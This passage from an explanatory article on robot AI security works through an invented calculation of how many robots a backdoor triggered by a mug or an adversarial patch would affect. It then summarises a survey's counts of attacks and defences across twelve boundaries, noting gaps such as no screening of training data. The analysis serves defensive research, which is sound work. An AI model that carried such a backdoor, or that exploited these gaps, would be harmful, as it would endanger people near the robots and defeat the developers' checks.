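where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Continuing the invented example, suppose the trigger is a mug that 30% of the robots will see, and that it works 90% of the time. The expected number is 1000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7 robots, compared with 10 for the patches. If the checkpoint does contain the backdoor, about 270 robots misbehave.

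The combined calculation also shows how much each defence would help.

| Invented defence | Expected robots affected by the backdoor | Expected robots affected by patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 10 |
| An audit that catches half of backdoored checkpoints | 1.35 | 10 |
| A patch filter that stops half of patches and no mugs | 2.7 | 5 |
| A motion limit that stops half of the harmful movements | 1.35 | 5 |

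The motion limit helps against both attacks because both end in a harmful movement. Only the audit halves the chance of a fleet-wide failure. A company might care about that more than the average, by which the audit looks like the least useful defence.

Experiments can separate the stages in the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers state where an attack enters and what it is meant to corrupt. They also advise continuing the test after the attack ends, to see whether stored experience, memory or later training preserves the effect. A patch test that stops when the patch is removed would miss any harm that passed into the next model.

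### Where the research is concentrated

Liu, Guo and colleagues catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences up to 15 August 2026. Of the 58 attack records, 30 date from 2026. The table shows how many records involve each of the survey's twelve boundaries.

| Boundary | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, models and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User's instruction | 15 | 8 |
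| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Text and objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Recorded state of the robot and its surroundings | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Motor control and availability | 5 | 18 |

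The columns add up to more than 58 and 61 because each record involves about 2.6 boundaries on average. BadVLA, for example, counts under training, cameras and actions. The table therefore shows which parts of robots researchers have studied, but not where the attacks begin.

Attack research concentrates on cameras and actions. Three-quarters of the defences cover actions, code or tools, which come near the end of the process. Defending these late stages makes sense if developers can't fully trust the model, but a check near the motors can't detect poisoned training data or a false note still in the robot's memory.

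The 12 defences listed under training and supply chain offer less protection against poisoning than one might expect from their number. Going by the survey's descriptions, only three target backdoors: TrustVLA, Bera and a method that checks a planner's structured output. Most of the others train or adjust a model to be safer or more robust in general. The survey describes none of the 12 as screening training data or verifying where a checkpoint came from.

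The attack and defence columns also cover different kinds of work. Liu, Guo and colleagues label 22 of the 61 defences as adjacent to the topic, compared with 3 of the 58 attacks. The defences include tools for detecting ordinary failures, such as a dropped object, whether or not an attack caused them. A ratio of 46 defences to 29 attacks therefore doesn't mean robot actions are well protected.

The counts also do not measure risk, as Liu, Guo and colleagues caution. An area can have few papers because attacks there are rare or because they are hard to study. Researchers can download OpenVLA, run it in LIBERO and measure precisely how often a new patch makes it fail, all without owning a robot. But testing an attack on a company's shared memory or cloud service requires access that few outsiders have.

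Unitree's G1, for example, was already on the market with serious flaws of a kind that few of the catalogued attacks involve. Estimating the risk would take information that the survey doesn't include: how many robots have a given weakness, how often people try to exploit it, and how much damage successful attacks do.
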